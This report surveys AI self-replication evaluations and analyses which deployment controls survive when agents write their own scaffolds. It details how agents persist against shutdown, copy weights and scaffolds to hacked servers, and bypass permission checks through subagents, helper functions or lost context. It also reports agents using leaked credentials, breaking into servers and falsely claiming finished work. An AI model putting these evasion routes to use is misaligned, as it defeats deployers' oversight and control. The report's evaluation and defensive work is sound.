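Agents have held funds. Truth Terminal, a chatbot, has a social-media account and manages a cryptocurrency wallet. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes secure hardware in which an agent can generate keys that nobody else, including its deployer, can extract. Spore.fun, launched in 2024, runs agents on a network with such hardware. These agents have their own wallets, issue tokens to fund their operation and create successor agents, though some lineages have died out.

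*Agent Inheritance Protocol* claims that nobody can stop an agent that runs this way. This claim seems too strong for a single copy. Sealed keys prevent others from spending the agent's money, but the owner of the hardware can still switch the agent off.

The evidence that agents can buy computing power is mixed. Some model services and cloud providers accept cryptocurrency, and Spore.fun's agents raise money for their own running costs. But Qu and colleagues find little evidence that agents can support themselves for long in realistic conditions. Most existing examples depend on a single source of income, usually a novelty cryptocurrency, so a change in one platform's rules could cut off that income.

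Replication has also worked, but in settings that people had prepared for it. Spore.fun exists to breed agents, and Dalek's copies ran on a host that Xie supplied. Xie points out that a stopped machine can't restart itself, so a person, the host or another machine has to do it. In one experiment, Xie killed one of three Dalek machines, and a neighbour was supposed to restart it, but a small error in the code the model had written prevented this. The machine corrected the code only after Xie sent it a diagnosis, and then the restart worked. None of this shows that an agent could keep creating copies faster than uncooperative providers removed them.

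Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. ITWeb argues that building one now requires procurement rather than research, because a deployer can already buy everything the four conditions require. That is plausible for a wallet or a server, but a deployer can't buy an agent a dependable income, and the evidence on agents' earnings is too weak to assume that an agent with a wallet and a server would earn one.

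People who launch such agents for profit also have a reason to keep some control. Qu and colleagues expect developers to prefer sharing a wallet with their agents, or receiving part of each agent's surplus, to giving agents fully independent wallets. If all the copies draw on one wallet, the developer can withdraw the money to stop them from buying more computing power.

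## How replication evaluations test scaffold-building

In autonomous replication, an AI system sets up and sustains further running copies of itself without human help. After paying for a second server, an agent still has to load its weights there using a program called a model server, and run a scaffold that sends requests to that program. Replication therefore includes building a scaffold or moving an existing one. Evaluators test for replication mainly because copies that spread could be hard to shut down. Their tests also provide evidence about whether a model can supply its own scaffold, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the evaluators provide and what they simulate.

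### Four agents in 2023

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes an early set of tests from ARC Evals, a research group now called METR. The researchers called the ability they were testing for "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system has it to the extent that it can make money, spend it on computing power, install its own weights and scaffold on new machines, improve itself, and change its approach when a strategy fails. The definition doesn't require a system to steal its own weights, because the researchers also wanted to cover models whose weights have already leaked.

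Researchers built four agents from two versions of GPT-4 and one of Claude. The simplest scaffold let the model run shell commands and write down its reasoning. The others could also start subagents and use a text-based web browser. Each agent attempted each of 12 tasks once, and a person graded the results. Three tasks involved parts of a successor agent, which is a new working agent that an existing agent sets up.

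| Task | What the agent had to produce | What went wrong in the four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Create language model agent | A new agent that calls a model through OpenAI's service | Reused its own scaffold's stop marker; kept failing to write a long text to a file; gave advice instead of doing the task; tried to use the new scaffold before finishing it |
| Automatically restart agent | A script that restarts the scaffold within five minutes of a crash or reboot | Two never started the scheduler; one got stuck trying to contact a hosting company; one guessed wrongly where the scaffold was |
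| Set up GPT-J | A rented server running an open model, using a supplied Amazon cloud account | One rented a server and downloaded the code, for partial credit; the others chose an unsuitable server, delegated badly or failed to save the access key |

Only the first task required the agent to write a new agent loop. The second was about keeping a loop running, and the third was about the model server. No agent completed any of the three tasks.

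In the restart task, the real scaffold ran on another machine, and the agent saw only a stand-in process. To test its restart script, the Claude agent tried to stop any process with "scaffolding" in its name. Kinniment and colleagues note that this command would have shut the agent down if the real scaffold had been running on the same machine as the stand-in.

The researchers also intervened during the runs, checking actions that would affect the outside world and simulating some of the results. When a model refused a task, they replaced the refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let it continue, because they were measuring ability rather than willingness. They concluded that these agents were far from able to replicate, but that the same models might do better with improved scaffolds or further training.

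### RepliBench

The UK's AI Security Institute tested a much wider range of skills two years later. Black, Stickland and colleagues (2025), in *RepliBench*, started from the outcome, a replicating agent, and worked backwards to what it would need. They kept splitting each requirement until they had pieces small enough to test. This produced 20 task families with 86 tasks in four domains, on which they compared five models. (The announcement, the AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, also gives counts of 65 tasks and seven models.)

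| Domain | Example task | Does it involve building a scaffold? |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copy a set of weights to another server despite security measures | No |
| Obtaining resources | Open an Amazon cloud account, with simulated email and text-message checks | No |
| Replicating onto compute | Deploy copies of an agent across a network of machines | Yes |
| Persistence | Build a system for controlling many machines, from a fixed specification | Partly, since it connects the machines that agents could run on |

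The tested model already had a working scaffold, since it ran as an agent in Inspect, the Institute's open-source evaluation framework, inside a sandbox. The evaluators simulated outside services, such as payment companies and cloud providers, where possible, so a model could learn to use a cloud provider's interface without dealing with a real provider's fraud department.

The headline results use a measure called pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

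pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

A model has a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts if its chance on each attempt is above about 6.7%. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 when Black and colleagues counted only the hardest variants. It could have scored above 50% on a task while failing nine attempts out of ten. This scoring is sensible for a step an agent can keep retrying, such as installing software, but too generous for a step where the first failure would alert someone.

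The models could rent cloud servers, write programs that spread by themselves, and copy weights out of weakly protected systems. They struggled with identity checks and with setting up an agent from scratch that would keep running reliably, so they were weakest at some of the work that makes a copy useful. A self-spreading program only has to repeat fixed instructions, but a lasting agent needs a model server, a loop that survives errors, and enough saved information to resume after an interruption.

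Some failures may not reflect a lack of skill. The AI Security Institute reports that models sometimes claimed to have finished without taking any action, or skipped parts of a task that looked ethically doubtful. Others noticed that the environment was simulated and then refused to continue.

### One successor-agent task, step by step

The RepliBench task most relevant to scaffold-building is Recursive Replication, in which an agent has to deploy copies of itself across a network of machines. Each copy consists of served model weights and an agent script that runs on them. The test then checks whether the copy can do the same task. The work divides into five steps.

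1. The agent gains the use of another machine in the test network. This step is about access and involves no scaffold-building.
2. It puts the weights on that machine and starts a model server. The new machine can now answer requests, but nothing there acts on the answers.
3. It installs an agent script and connects it to the model server. This is scaffold-building, because the script contains the agent loop.
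4. It gives the new agent its task and starts it. This is also scaffold-building, since the prompt is part of the scaffold.
5. The successor repeats the task on a further machine. The original agent does nothing here, but any weakness in what it built now matters.

The description doesn't specify who writes the agent script. If the tested model writes it, step 3 resembles the 2023 "create language model agent" task. If the model copies an existing script, step 3 tests only whether it can install and configure that script.

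Step 5 makes the test much stricter than checking that the copy is running. A scaffold can answer a short question and still fail after an hour because it never shortens its history or because a command hangs. These faults are more likely to show when the successor has to finish a long task. Recursive Replication is in one of the two domains where the models did worst.

### Copying a finished scaffold

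In the same year, a Fudan University team in Shanghai reported much higher success in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). The team tested 32 systems built on different open models and found that 11 could copy themselves. The best succeeded in seven of ten trials. One successful model had only about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer.

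Each model received a complete scaffold with a shell, a fixed format for planning, and a memory that dropped the oldest messages when full. The project folder contained the agent's source code, the weights, a script to launch the model server, and a program to start the agent. Without a list of steps to follow, the model had to copy this folder to a second container (an isolated environment that behaves much like a separate computer), install the software it needed, and start the server and the agent. The researchers had removed some packages from the installation list, so the model had to work out what was missing.

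Both containers ran on one physical server. To get the second container, the model had to log in to an imitation of Google's authorisation service, using details from its prompt. A trial succeeded if the model server and the agent were running in the second container and the agent answered a greeting.

One run with a Mistral model shows that this required competent troubleshooting, though a person had already written the file that starts the server. The model's first command failed because the program was not on the search path, and after fixing that, it guessed the wrong file twice. It then read one of the scripts, searched the folder for the right term, found the launch file and started the server.

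Pan and colleagues consider the task in their Fudan study harder than earlier ones because the copy must have the same functions as the original and could, in principle, copy itself again. But their comparison of earlier tests shows that the task requires less scaffold-building than the ARC Evals tests, in which the agent had to make a new scaffold itself. In a Google DeepMind test, the agent installed an existing web-browsing agent, and in OpenAI's there was no scaffold code to transfer.

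This difference could explain some of the disagreement between the studies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind concluded that their own models couldn't yet complete many of the relevant tasks, even though those models ranked higher on general leaderboards than the ones the Fudan team tested. The team suspects that the companies' scaffolds failed to bring out what the models could do. That may be right, but the companies hadn't published enough about their scaffolds to separate this effect from the difference in tasks.

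The team also ran a one-off test of persistence, telling an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B to find its own program and prevent it from being killed. The agent set up a background service to restart the program whenever someone stopped it, and the service worked when the researchers tested it. All four of the 2023 agents had failed at a similar task, although we can't judge the newer agent's reliability from a single success.

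### Scoring replication and persistence separately

An agent that copies itself may not be able to keep the copy running. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) therefore rates replication and persistence separately, each from 0 to 5. The replication scale runs from copying a file to managing copies across many systems. The persistence scale starts with a process that ends when its parent process does and goes up to code hidden in hardware.

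The five tasks cover only levels 0 to 2 on each scale. The agent has to copy its own code, start another process, leave a background process running, schedule a program to restart, and copy its code into a neighbouring container. The researchers supplied a standard scaffold, which included an unrestricted shell by default, and ran everything in containers. Eight models together passed 26 of the 40 model-task combinations.

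These tasks need very little scaffold-building. The model doesn't transfer any weights, and in the second and fourth tasks it can use a harmless command or script instead of an agent. A model can also pass all five without creating a copy that keeps running on another container, because the task that involves reaching another container doesn't require persistence.

The combined score is harder to interpret than the two scales. For each task it is

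R = 100 · g · D · V · S · I · e^(−P)

where g gives full credit for success and up to half for partial progress, D measures how many generations of copies there are, V speed, S how few events a monitor detects, I the quality of reasoning, tool use and recovery, and P the use of computing resources. Speed is V = 1/(1 + t/τ), where t is the time to the first copy and τ the expected time.

Suppose one agent passes a task but takes nine times the expected time, so g · V = 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. Another makes its first copy on schedule but fails after 80% of the work, so g · V = 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the other factors are equal, the failed attempt scores twice as high. In the published results, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all five tasks and scored 7.58 overall, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two and scored 52.76. Raizada and colleagues describe the score as a measure of efficiency, so the number of tasks passed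 is a better guide to what these models can do.

### The trend and newer models

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) shows that scores on RepliBench rose quickly. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

This doesn't mean that an agent could complete the whole process in 60% of attempts. With a 60% chance at each of four necessary, independent stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). Performance also differs by stage. In the third quarter of 2025, the best models still did well at obtaining money and computing power, but poorly at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. The average can rise mainly because models improve at stages that need no scaffold.

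In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the whole sequence. Agents were told to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working model there, which required them to transfer the weights, install a model server, and copy the scaffold. The models ran in ready-made scaffolds that automatically approved every command. Open models from the Qwen family used Codex or Qwen Code, while Claude and GPT models used a simple scaffold with one shell tool. Most runs took place in containers on an isolated network.

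Claude and GPT models couldn't copy their own weights, which stay on their developers' servers, so they installed a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model instead. The table gives results for three generations of Claude and counts only runs in which the model didn't refuse.

| Stage reached | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a refusal | 36 | 37 | 36 |
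| Full control of the target | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Weights copied | 8 | 32 | 35 |
| Model server started | 4 | 26 | 34 |
| Installed model answers requests | 2 | 6 | 29 |

The success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months because newer models were better at moving very large files and getting a model server to work. Opus 4 already broke in every time. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of the runs it didn't refuse, up from zero for GPT-5. It refused 46 of 82 runs, so its success rate over all runs was about 15%.

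The last row of the table doesn't necessarily show that a model rebuilt its scaffold, because a run counted as a success once the installed model answered requests, even if no agent was running on it. In the notation used earlier, a success shows a working θ on the new machine, but not necessarily a working Σ. The installed model also had a different θ from the model that installed it. When the same Qwen model did the task itself, it succeeded in 19% of the runs it didn't refuse, so if Opus 4.6 installed it, it would probably be much worse than Opus at continuing the chain.

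Air and colleagues also tested chains, in which each copy had to attack another server. In most of these runs, the researchers' software started the next agent, so the test left out one part of scaffold-building. In a stricter version, the subagent that had set up the copy also had to start the next agent. The large Qwen model managed this in 2 of 32 runs, and a smaller one in 1 of 16.

One longer run had no such help. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a rented machine in Canada. The agent installed its weights and scaffold on a server in the United States, passed on the prompt and started its successor there. That copy did the same in Finland, and the last copy ran in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers ended the experiment. The servers had suitable processors and easily exploited vulnerabilities, and the researchers had arranged for each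 agent to find the next server under a known name. The run is strong evidence that a small open model can reinstall its own working scaffold several times, but it doesn't show how often this would succeed or how long the copies would last.

The supplied scaffold also caused some of the failures. The large Qwen model gained full control in 30 runs, but started the subagent meant to install the copy in only 15. After that point, Air and colleagues attribute most failures to full context windows and transfers that timed out. Better instructions for handing over the work might therefore have raised the model's score without changing its weights.

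### Copies that leave the weights where they are

An agent doesn't need to transfer weights if its copy can call the same hosted model. Xie's Dalek already worked this way. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay from early 2026, describes the general case using OpenClaw, whose code anyone can download. OpenClaw agents differ from one another only in a few text files, totaling about 50 kilobytes. The Qwen weights in the previous study took up about 119 gigabytes, more than two million times as much.

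In the essay's example, Alice tells her agent, BobClaw, to copy itself to DigitalOcean, a cloud company. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her login to rent a server, installs OpenClaw there, copies over its text files and starts the new agent. The two agents now have the same instructions and memory, and neither has touched the weights. If the original is (θ, Σ), the copy uses the same θ on the model provider's computers and a copy of Σ on Alice's new server.

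BobClaw doesn't have to write a scaffold either, since most of Σ comes from a public download. The hard parts are paying for the server and keeping access to a model. As with Dalek, the provider can cut off the copy's access, and the copy then has to switch to another model or stop. A copy with its own weights doesn't depend on a provider for model access, but it needs much more expensive hardware.

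A test centred on weights can miss this route because of how it defines replication or which models it includes. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as copying the weights, application code and runtime environment, so BobClaw's copy would not count as a replica. Pan and colleagues excluded models available only through an online service because a copy would stop working if the company shut down its server. That exclusion makes sense when testing whether a system can keep running without its developer, but it leaves many of the most capable models out of any test of whether an agent can set up more agents.

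A test can also miss scaffold-only replication if evaluators combine the results and treat every ability as essential. A model that can't get past the protection around its weights may still be able to copy its scaffold if it can rent a server and start an agent on it. RepliBench partly avoids this problem because it measures the domains separately and includes a case in which the model is available only through an online service. The 2023 task of writing an agent that calls OpenAI's service was also close to scaffold-only replication, since it required no weights.

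*Personality self-replicators* proposes tests for this route. Evaluators would take a complete agent, such as OpenClaw or Claude Code, and check whether it could open and fund a hosting account, get itself running there, stay active for about a week and make further copies. They would separately measure how often it tries to do this. Running the test for a week would show whether a copy lasts, which most existing tests don't check. A copy that answers a greeting may still run out of money or crash the next day.

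### How to interpret a pass or a failure

Passing a replication evaluation is evidence only that the model can do the parts it had to do itself. People wrote the scaffold in both the Fudan trials and the chain from Canada to India, so neither result shows that the models could have written one. The strongest evidence that models can write scaffolds comes from the tests described earlier, which used ordinary tasks rather than replication.

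This limitation is less reassuring for deployers than it sounds, because an agent that can download a scaffold doesn't need to invent one. Installing a public scaffold with a new prompt and new permissions may be enough to move the agent outside the settings the deployer chose.

Results from simplified tests also don't transfer directly to the real world. RepliBench's components are easier than the actions they represent, and the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that even a perfect score wouldn't establish that a model could replicate. It also wouldn't show that a model would try to replicate without being told to. But if replication really requires every component in the benchmark and a model can't perform one of them, the model probably can't replicate by that route.

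That argument works only if the failure reflects the model's ability, and a weak supplied scaffold alone can cause a failure. In the 2023 tests, the scaffold used a stop marker to detect where a command ended. One agent used the same marker in the new agent it was writing, so text meant for the new agent could interfere with the original one. A different command format would have avoided this collision without any change to θ.

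These effects vary in size by model and task. On software problems, the AI Security Institute found that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% over a minimal one, though the gap has since narrowed. Evaluators can reduce the uncertainty by running the same replication task in several strong scaffolds and reading the failed runs. If the model repeatedly chooses the wrong approach, a low score is fairly good evidence that it can't do the task. If it chooses a workable approach but loses the server's address when the scaffold shortens its history, the low score mostly reflects the scaffold.

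## Which limits on autonomy hold when the model writes the scaffold

When an agent starts a copy of itself in a newly downloaded scaffold, the copy isn't bound by limits that were part of the old one. The same happens on a smaller scale when a model rewrites its own agent loop. Whether a deployment-level control survives depends mostly on which software enforces it. A scaffold written by the model may be able to omit the control, may inherit it from the environment it runs in, or may have no way to reach it.

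| Where the control sits | Example | If the model writes the scaffold | What can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Ask before deleting anything" | Can omit it | The model ignores it, or it drops out of the history |
| Agent loop | A limit of 12 turns; a line that waits for a yes | Can omit it | Any edit to the loop |
| Permission rules in the runtime | A rule that denies `git push` | Inherits it, if the new code acts through that runtime | A command in a form the rule doesn't match |
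| Sandbox and network | Access to one folder only; no open internet | Inherits it | A gap in the boundary, or an approved exception |
| Credentials and accounts | A key that can read a database but not write to it | Cannot reach it | Other credentials the agent finds; accounts it opens elsewhere |
| Model provider | A usage limit; a revoked key | Cannot reach it | Another provider, or open weights |

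### Prompts and loop settings

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that a prompt makes a forbidden action less likely but can't prevent it.

Claude Code's auto mode falls in between. Its classifier, itself a model, treats a prohibition in the chat as a reason to block. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes that its default rules would have allowed. Claude can't lift a conditional ban by concluding that the condition has been met. But the classifier finds the ban by re-reading the conversation each time, so the ban can disappear when the scaffold shortens the history, according to Anthropic's page on permission modes.

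Models that write their own scaffolds tend to add code early on that shortens the history. In Xu's study, GPT-5.6 Luna's version could delete the user's requests, including any prohibitions, even though the edit had nothing to do with safety.

Loop settings are just as easy to lose, and ordinary optimisation works against them. In Shah and Kathrotia's experiment, a model proposed a higher turn limit, which failed validation only because of its score and token use. An approval step would probably fare worse, because nobody is there to approve requests during automated test runs. Each request would end in a failed task, so a scaffold without the step would score higher. A deployer who wants such limits to last has to keep them out of the files the model can edit, as Xu did with the interface that records every model call and command.

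### What scripts and subagents inherit

In Claude Code, a workflow script can act only by starting subagents. According to Anthropic's workflow documentation, the subagents' tool calls go through the same permission checks and sandboxing as any other call in the session. Permission rules are kept outside the script, so Claude can't omit one when writing it. If the user has denied a command, the denial applies to all 40 subagents in the earlier time-zone example, even in bypassPermissions mode, which skips nearly all prompts.

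Subagents also inherit permissive settings. Anthropic warns in its developer documentation that when the main session runs in bypassPermissions or auto mode, all of its subagents do too.

Another rule separates the user's requests from text that Claude writes. In auto mode, the user can clear many blocks by naming the action and what makes it dangerous, such as a push that overwrites the history of a particular branch. Claude could write the same words into a script, so Claude Code marks the prompt that a script passes to a subagent as computed text, and the classifier doesn't count it as a request from the user. Even if Claude wrote "the user has approved this" into 40 prompts, that shouldn't clear any blocks.

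The classifier checks a subagent's task before the subagent starts, its actions during the run, and its work before the main agent reads the report. The last check only attaches a warning to a suspicious report. In auto mode, Claude Code also ignores any permission mode set in the subagent's definition file, which matters because Claude may have written that file.

By default, the classifier blocks Claude from launching an agent loop that runs without human approval or a sandbox. This includes loops Claude wrote itself and other vendors' agents with their approvals switched off. The programmer's agent could still write such a loop, but could start it only if the classifier failed to detect it.

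An agent might also try to change the rules by editing Claude Code's settings files. Claude Code protects these files, so no allow rule can approve a write to them in advance. A settings file in the project folder also can't turn on auto mode or bypassPermissions mode. In bypassPermissions mode, however, writes to protected files go through without a prompt.

Claude can also write mods, a newer type of add-on whose code runs inside Claude Code. An installed mod can approve some calls that a deny rule would block, so scaffold code written by the model could loosen a permission rule. Claude Code protects the folder where Claude saves its mods, but a user who installs one without reading it may be giving up a rule they thought was fixed.

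Other scaffolds pass fewer restrictions on to subagents. *Harness Engineering* found that in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, subagents inherit only the main agent's deny rules. *AuthorityLens* (2026), which audited OpenCode's permissions, shows that as a result the exploring subagent may read a `.env` file, where developers often keep passwords, without asking, although the main agent has to ask first. The main agent could apparently avoid the prompt by delegating the read. The exploring subagent can't use the editing tool, but it can run shell commands, which can also change files.

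*DelegateGuard* (2026) gives a formal rule that would rule out this kind of gap. A parent with grant G_p may create a child with grant G_c only if

purpose(G_c) ⪯ purpose(G_p)

labels(G_c) ⊆ labels(G_p)

operations(G_c) ⊆ operations(G_p)

sinks(G_c) ⊆ sinks(G_p)

depth(G_c) < depth(G_p)

The symbol ⪯ means that the child's purpose is the same as the parent's or narrower, and ⊆ means that the child's set contains nothing the parent's lacks. Labels mark the data that a grant covers, sinks are the places where output may go, and depth limits how many generations may follow. An agent that may summarise confidential contracts could create a subagent that only formats the summary. If the agent tried to let that subagent send text to an outside web address, the system would refuse. Depth falls with each generation, so every chain of subagents ends. But the rule doesn't limit how many children an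 agent has, so the agent could create 40 formatters with identical grants.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to code that an agent writes for itself. L3M is an agent runtime from Amazon, written in Lean, a programming language whose compiler can check mathematical proofs. At the start, L3M creates a token for each permission in the agent's grant, such as access to one directory or a network allowance. Any operation that accesses files, processes or the network needs the matching token.

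Suppose an agent keeps reading every file in a folder to collect unfinished items. It can write those steps once as a program and use the program as a tool. The program must declare which tokens it needs, and L3M admits it only if the agent already holds them. A person can read this declaration without reading the code. The new tool gives the agent no new access, whereas Xie's Dalek granted itself every power its new component requested.

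In L3M, a human makes the first grant, each child's grant is checked against its parent's, and no agent can grant itself anything. Parents also lend their children part of their own budget, which limits what 40 identical children could spend. Eisenach and colleagues prove several of these properties, with exceptions. For example, they don't prove that an agent can't forge a token; the build process is supposed to prevent that.

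### An email function outside the governed tool

Inheritance protects only against actions that pass through the runtime in a form it recognises. In an example from Kaptein and colleagues, the organisation's checks apply to every message an agent sends through its email tool. The agent can also execute code, so it writes a helper function that sends email directly, bypassing the tool and its checks.

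Their broader argument is that rules about single actions can't catch many of the violations that organisations care about. Reading a database may be harmless, and so may sending an email, but reading confidential data and then emailing an outsider could be a leak. They propose a policy engine, a program that judges each proposed step in light of the steps before it. For each policy j, it calculates

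p_j(A, P, s, G) ∈ [0, 1]

which is the probability that step s would violate the policy. A is the agent, P is the path it has taken so far, and G is a shared record covering all of the organisation's agents. The probability of violating at least one policy is then

v = 1 − Π_j (1 − p_j)

if the policies are independent. Two policies with scores of 0.5 and 0.2 give v = 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. Depending on v, the engine lets the step run, pauses to ask a person, or ends the task. Ordinary access control is the special case that looks only at A and the type of step.

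Suppose the most sensitive document an agent has read rates 8 out of 10. Under one of the paper's example policies, any attempt to send data outside scores 0.8, so the engine would probably stop an email sent with the governed tool. But the helper function reaches the engine as a different type of step, such as "run this script". Unless the engine inspects the script, it detects no outgoing message and scores the step 0.

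Kaptein and colleagues also suggest storing a hash of the agent's definition, a short code that changes whenever the definition does. The engine would not start a task if the hash no longer matched. This would catch a prompt edited between tasks, but not a function written during one. An agent like Xu's, which revised its scaffold after every batch, would fail the check each time until someone registered the new version.

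Kaptein and colleagues list this as an open problem. They distinguish voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the engine but can skip the call, from enforced compliance, where every action must pass through the engine. Enforcement depends on the agent staying inside the governed environment, which an agent that executes code may be able to leave. In the implementation they describe, agents call the engine before each step, so a model that rewrote the loop could presumably leave out the call. They report no experiments, and two of them are affiliated with the company that develops the engine.

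Claude Code has a similar weakness. In its optional Code Mode, Claude writes code that makes several tool calls. The classifier reviews the code once before it runs, but doesn't review the calls inside it. Deny rules still apply to those calls, but Anthropic warns that Claude can run shell commands in forms the rules don't match.

Users often widen this gap themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved shell commands in advance. Many of these rules approved any Python or JavaScript program, which in practice approves almost anything the model can write. Auto mode does not apply rules this broad.

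A deployer can stop the email function more reliably at the network. If only the governed tool can reach a mail server, the function still runs but its connection fails. Kaptein and colleagues agree that code execution has to be restricted or sandboxed in the infrastructure, because a policy alone isn't enough.

### Sandboxes, credentials and providers

Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes a sandbox in which the user chooses which files and network domains shell commands may access. The operating system enforces these limits on each command and every process it starts, so they also apply to an agent loop launched from that shell, even if the model wrote all its code.

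The sandbox doesn't cover everything in the session. Anthropic's guide to sandbox environments recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a sandbox or container so that the boundary also covers its built-in tools and any outside tool servers. By default, Claude Code can also retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox, and in bypassPermissions mode the retry needs no approval. A strict setting turns these retries off. In auto mode, the network limit is partly the model's proposal, because Claude names the hosts a command needs and the classifier decides whether to allow access to them.

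The isolation a deployer intends may also be incomplete. The test environment for Mythos 5 was supposed to be offline, but a configuration error had left it connected. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during a security evaluation. Deployers therefore need to test a boundary with agents that can write code, because a description of the set-up doesn't show what those agents can reach.

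Limits set by credentials hold better because a separate system checks them. A database rejects a write made with a read-only key, whatever scaffold sent the request. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues that restricting an agent's access to resources is more practical than restricting everything it might do. But the agent may find other credentials, as Mythos 5 did when an outside company's system leaked them. Claude Code's classifier now blocks attempts to read keys that belong to the host machine rather than to the task, but this again relies on a model's judgement.

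L3M also separates duties so that no process that can read private data may send it, which would help even when an agent has legitimate access. If a step in a container has private source code available, neither that step nor any later step in the same plan has network access. The email function would then fail whenever the message contained confidential data.

Where the agent works determines how many of these controls the deployer can operate. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents governed by a single organisation, agents from several organisations under shared rules, and agents on the open internet. On the open internet, other parties operate many of the controls. For example, Anthropic's instruction to stay offline failed, and PyPI removed the package that Mythos 5 had published.

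The model provider can limit an agent as long as the agent depends on that provider. It can revoke an API key, and Anthropic can also turn off auto mode remotely. Subagents' requests count towards the same usage limits as the main conversation, so starting 1,000 subagents doesn't raise those limits.

Newer versions of Claude Code also have Anthropic's servers review actions as part of the session's model requests. If a server that reviews the session returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies the action. The agent can't edit the software on those servers, but the review only works if Claude Code requests it and enforces the result. A loop the agent wrote to call the model directly would presumably do neither. An agent running open weights on its own machine would have no provider to review its actions.

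### A thousand approvals or one

Mandatory approval can fail even when the runtime enforces it perfectly, because a person has to read the requests. In a hypothetical workflow, 40 subagents each make 25 tool calls. If every call needs approval, the user has to approve 1,000 calls, which takes about 2.8 hours at ten seconds each. Approving the plan instead requires only one decision.

That decision covers much less. The plan may show that 40 subagents will each check one file, but not that one of them will later try to upload its file. After the user approves the plan, the permission rules and the sandbox have to stop the upload. Anthropic suggests updating the allow rules before a long run to include the tools the subagents need, which means the user makes most decisions before anyone knows what the subagents will do.

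Still, a person asked to approve 1,000 prompts wouldn't consider each one carefully. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the difference doesn't show that they spot more dangers in plans.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. During a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In the invented example, 950 of the 1,000 approvals come after the first 50. If a dangerous command were equally likely at any point and these rates applied, the user would refuse it about 0.05 × 17% + 0.95 × 5% ≈ 5.6% of the time.

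The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate didn't fall in longer sessions. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users. But real users would have to be several times more careful than the testers to match the classifier. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this result, because it benefits when its agents run for longer. In tests with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier missed 7% of synthetic attacks even after Anthropic had improved it.

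Claude Code used to ask for manual approval by default. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It later did the same for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, and on 22 October it announced a similar change for most of its other Claude apps.

This raised the agent's autonomy for users who had never chosen a mode, without them doing anything. The classifier now answers most requests that used to go to the user, and a person takes over only after repeated blocks or for a few kinds of action. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions. The user moves from approver towards observer, in the terms of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*.

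L3M is designed to keep a person involved by asking them fewer questions. Agents don't need to ask before reading files, making edits the runtime can undo, or taking actions whose scope a token already limits. For anything else, the agent first discusses the action with a reviewing model that has no tools, to look for a safer way to do the same work. If they don't find one, the user sees a description of the action's effect rather than a shell command. If 990 of the 1,000 calls in the example fell into the three permitted categories, the user would have ten decisions to make and could spend several minutes on each.

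### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues suggest a control outside the deployment. An independent body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent together with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level. The body would then run its own tests.

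In one proposed test, the agent first works alone. If it fails to reach a set success rate, a user gives it more and more help until it does. The least help it needs determines its autonomy level.

A certificate describes an agent but enforces nothing by itself. It also lapses when the agent's specifications change, which may happen constantly if the agent builds its own scaffold. The agent in Xu's study produced seven new versions of its scaffold in a single run. Certifying each version would be slow, and a certificate for the first would give little information about the seventh. The proposed test has the same problem, because an agent that improves its own scaffold may need less help than it did when tested.

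A certificate could instead cover only what the model can't rewrite, such as the permission rules, the sandbox and the mandatory approvals. This would work for some of the five levels. A runtime can enforce the approvals required at levels 1 and 4, but no external rule can ensure that a level 3 agent asks its user good questions.

The certificate would also have to require that a person gives the approvals, because Feng and colleagues allow the approver to be another AI agent. It would still be useful for a self-revising agent if it listed the actions that need human approval and tests showed that code written by the agent couldn't bypass that approval, though it would certify the deployment rather than the agent.

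### Who sets the level of autonomy

There is a good case that the deployer still sets an agent's autonomy by granting access. In L3M, all authority traces back to a grant that a human made. In Claude Code, an administrator can turn off workflows, auto mode and bypassPermissions mode for a whole organisation. Even a model that is very good at writing scaffolds can't do much with them if it has no shell, network or tool for starting subagents. On this view, model-written scaffolds change which settings matter, but people still choose those settings.

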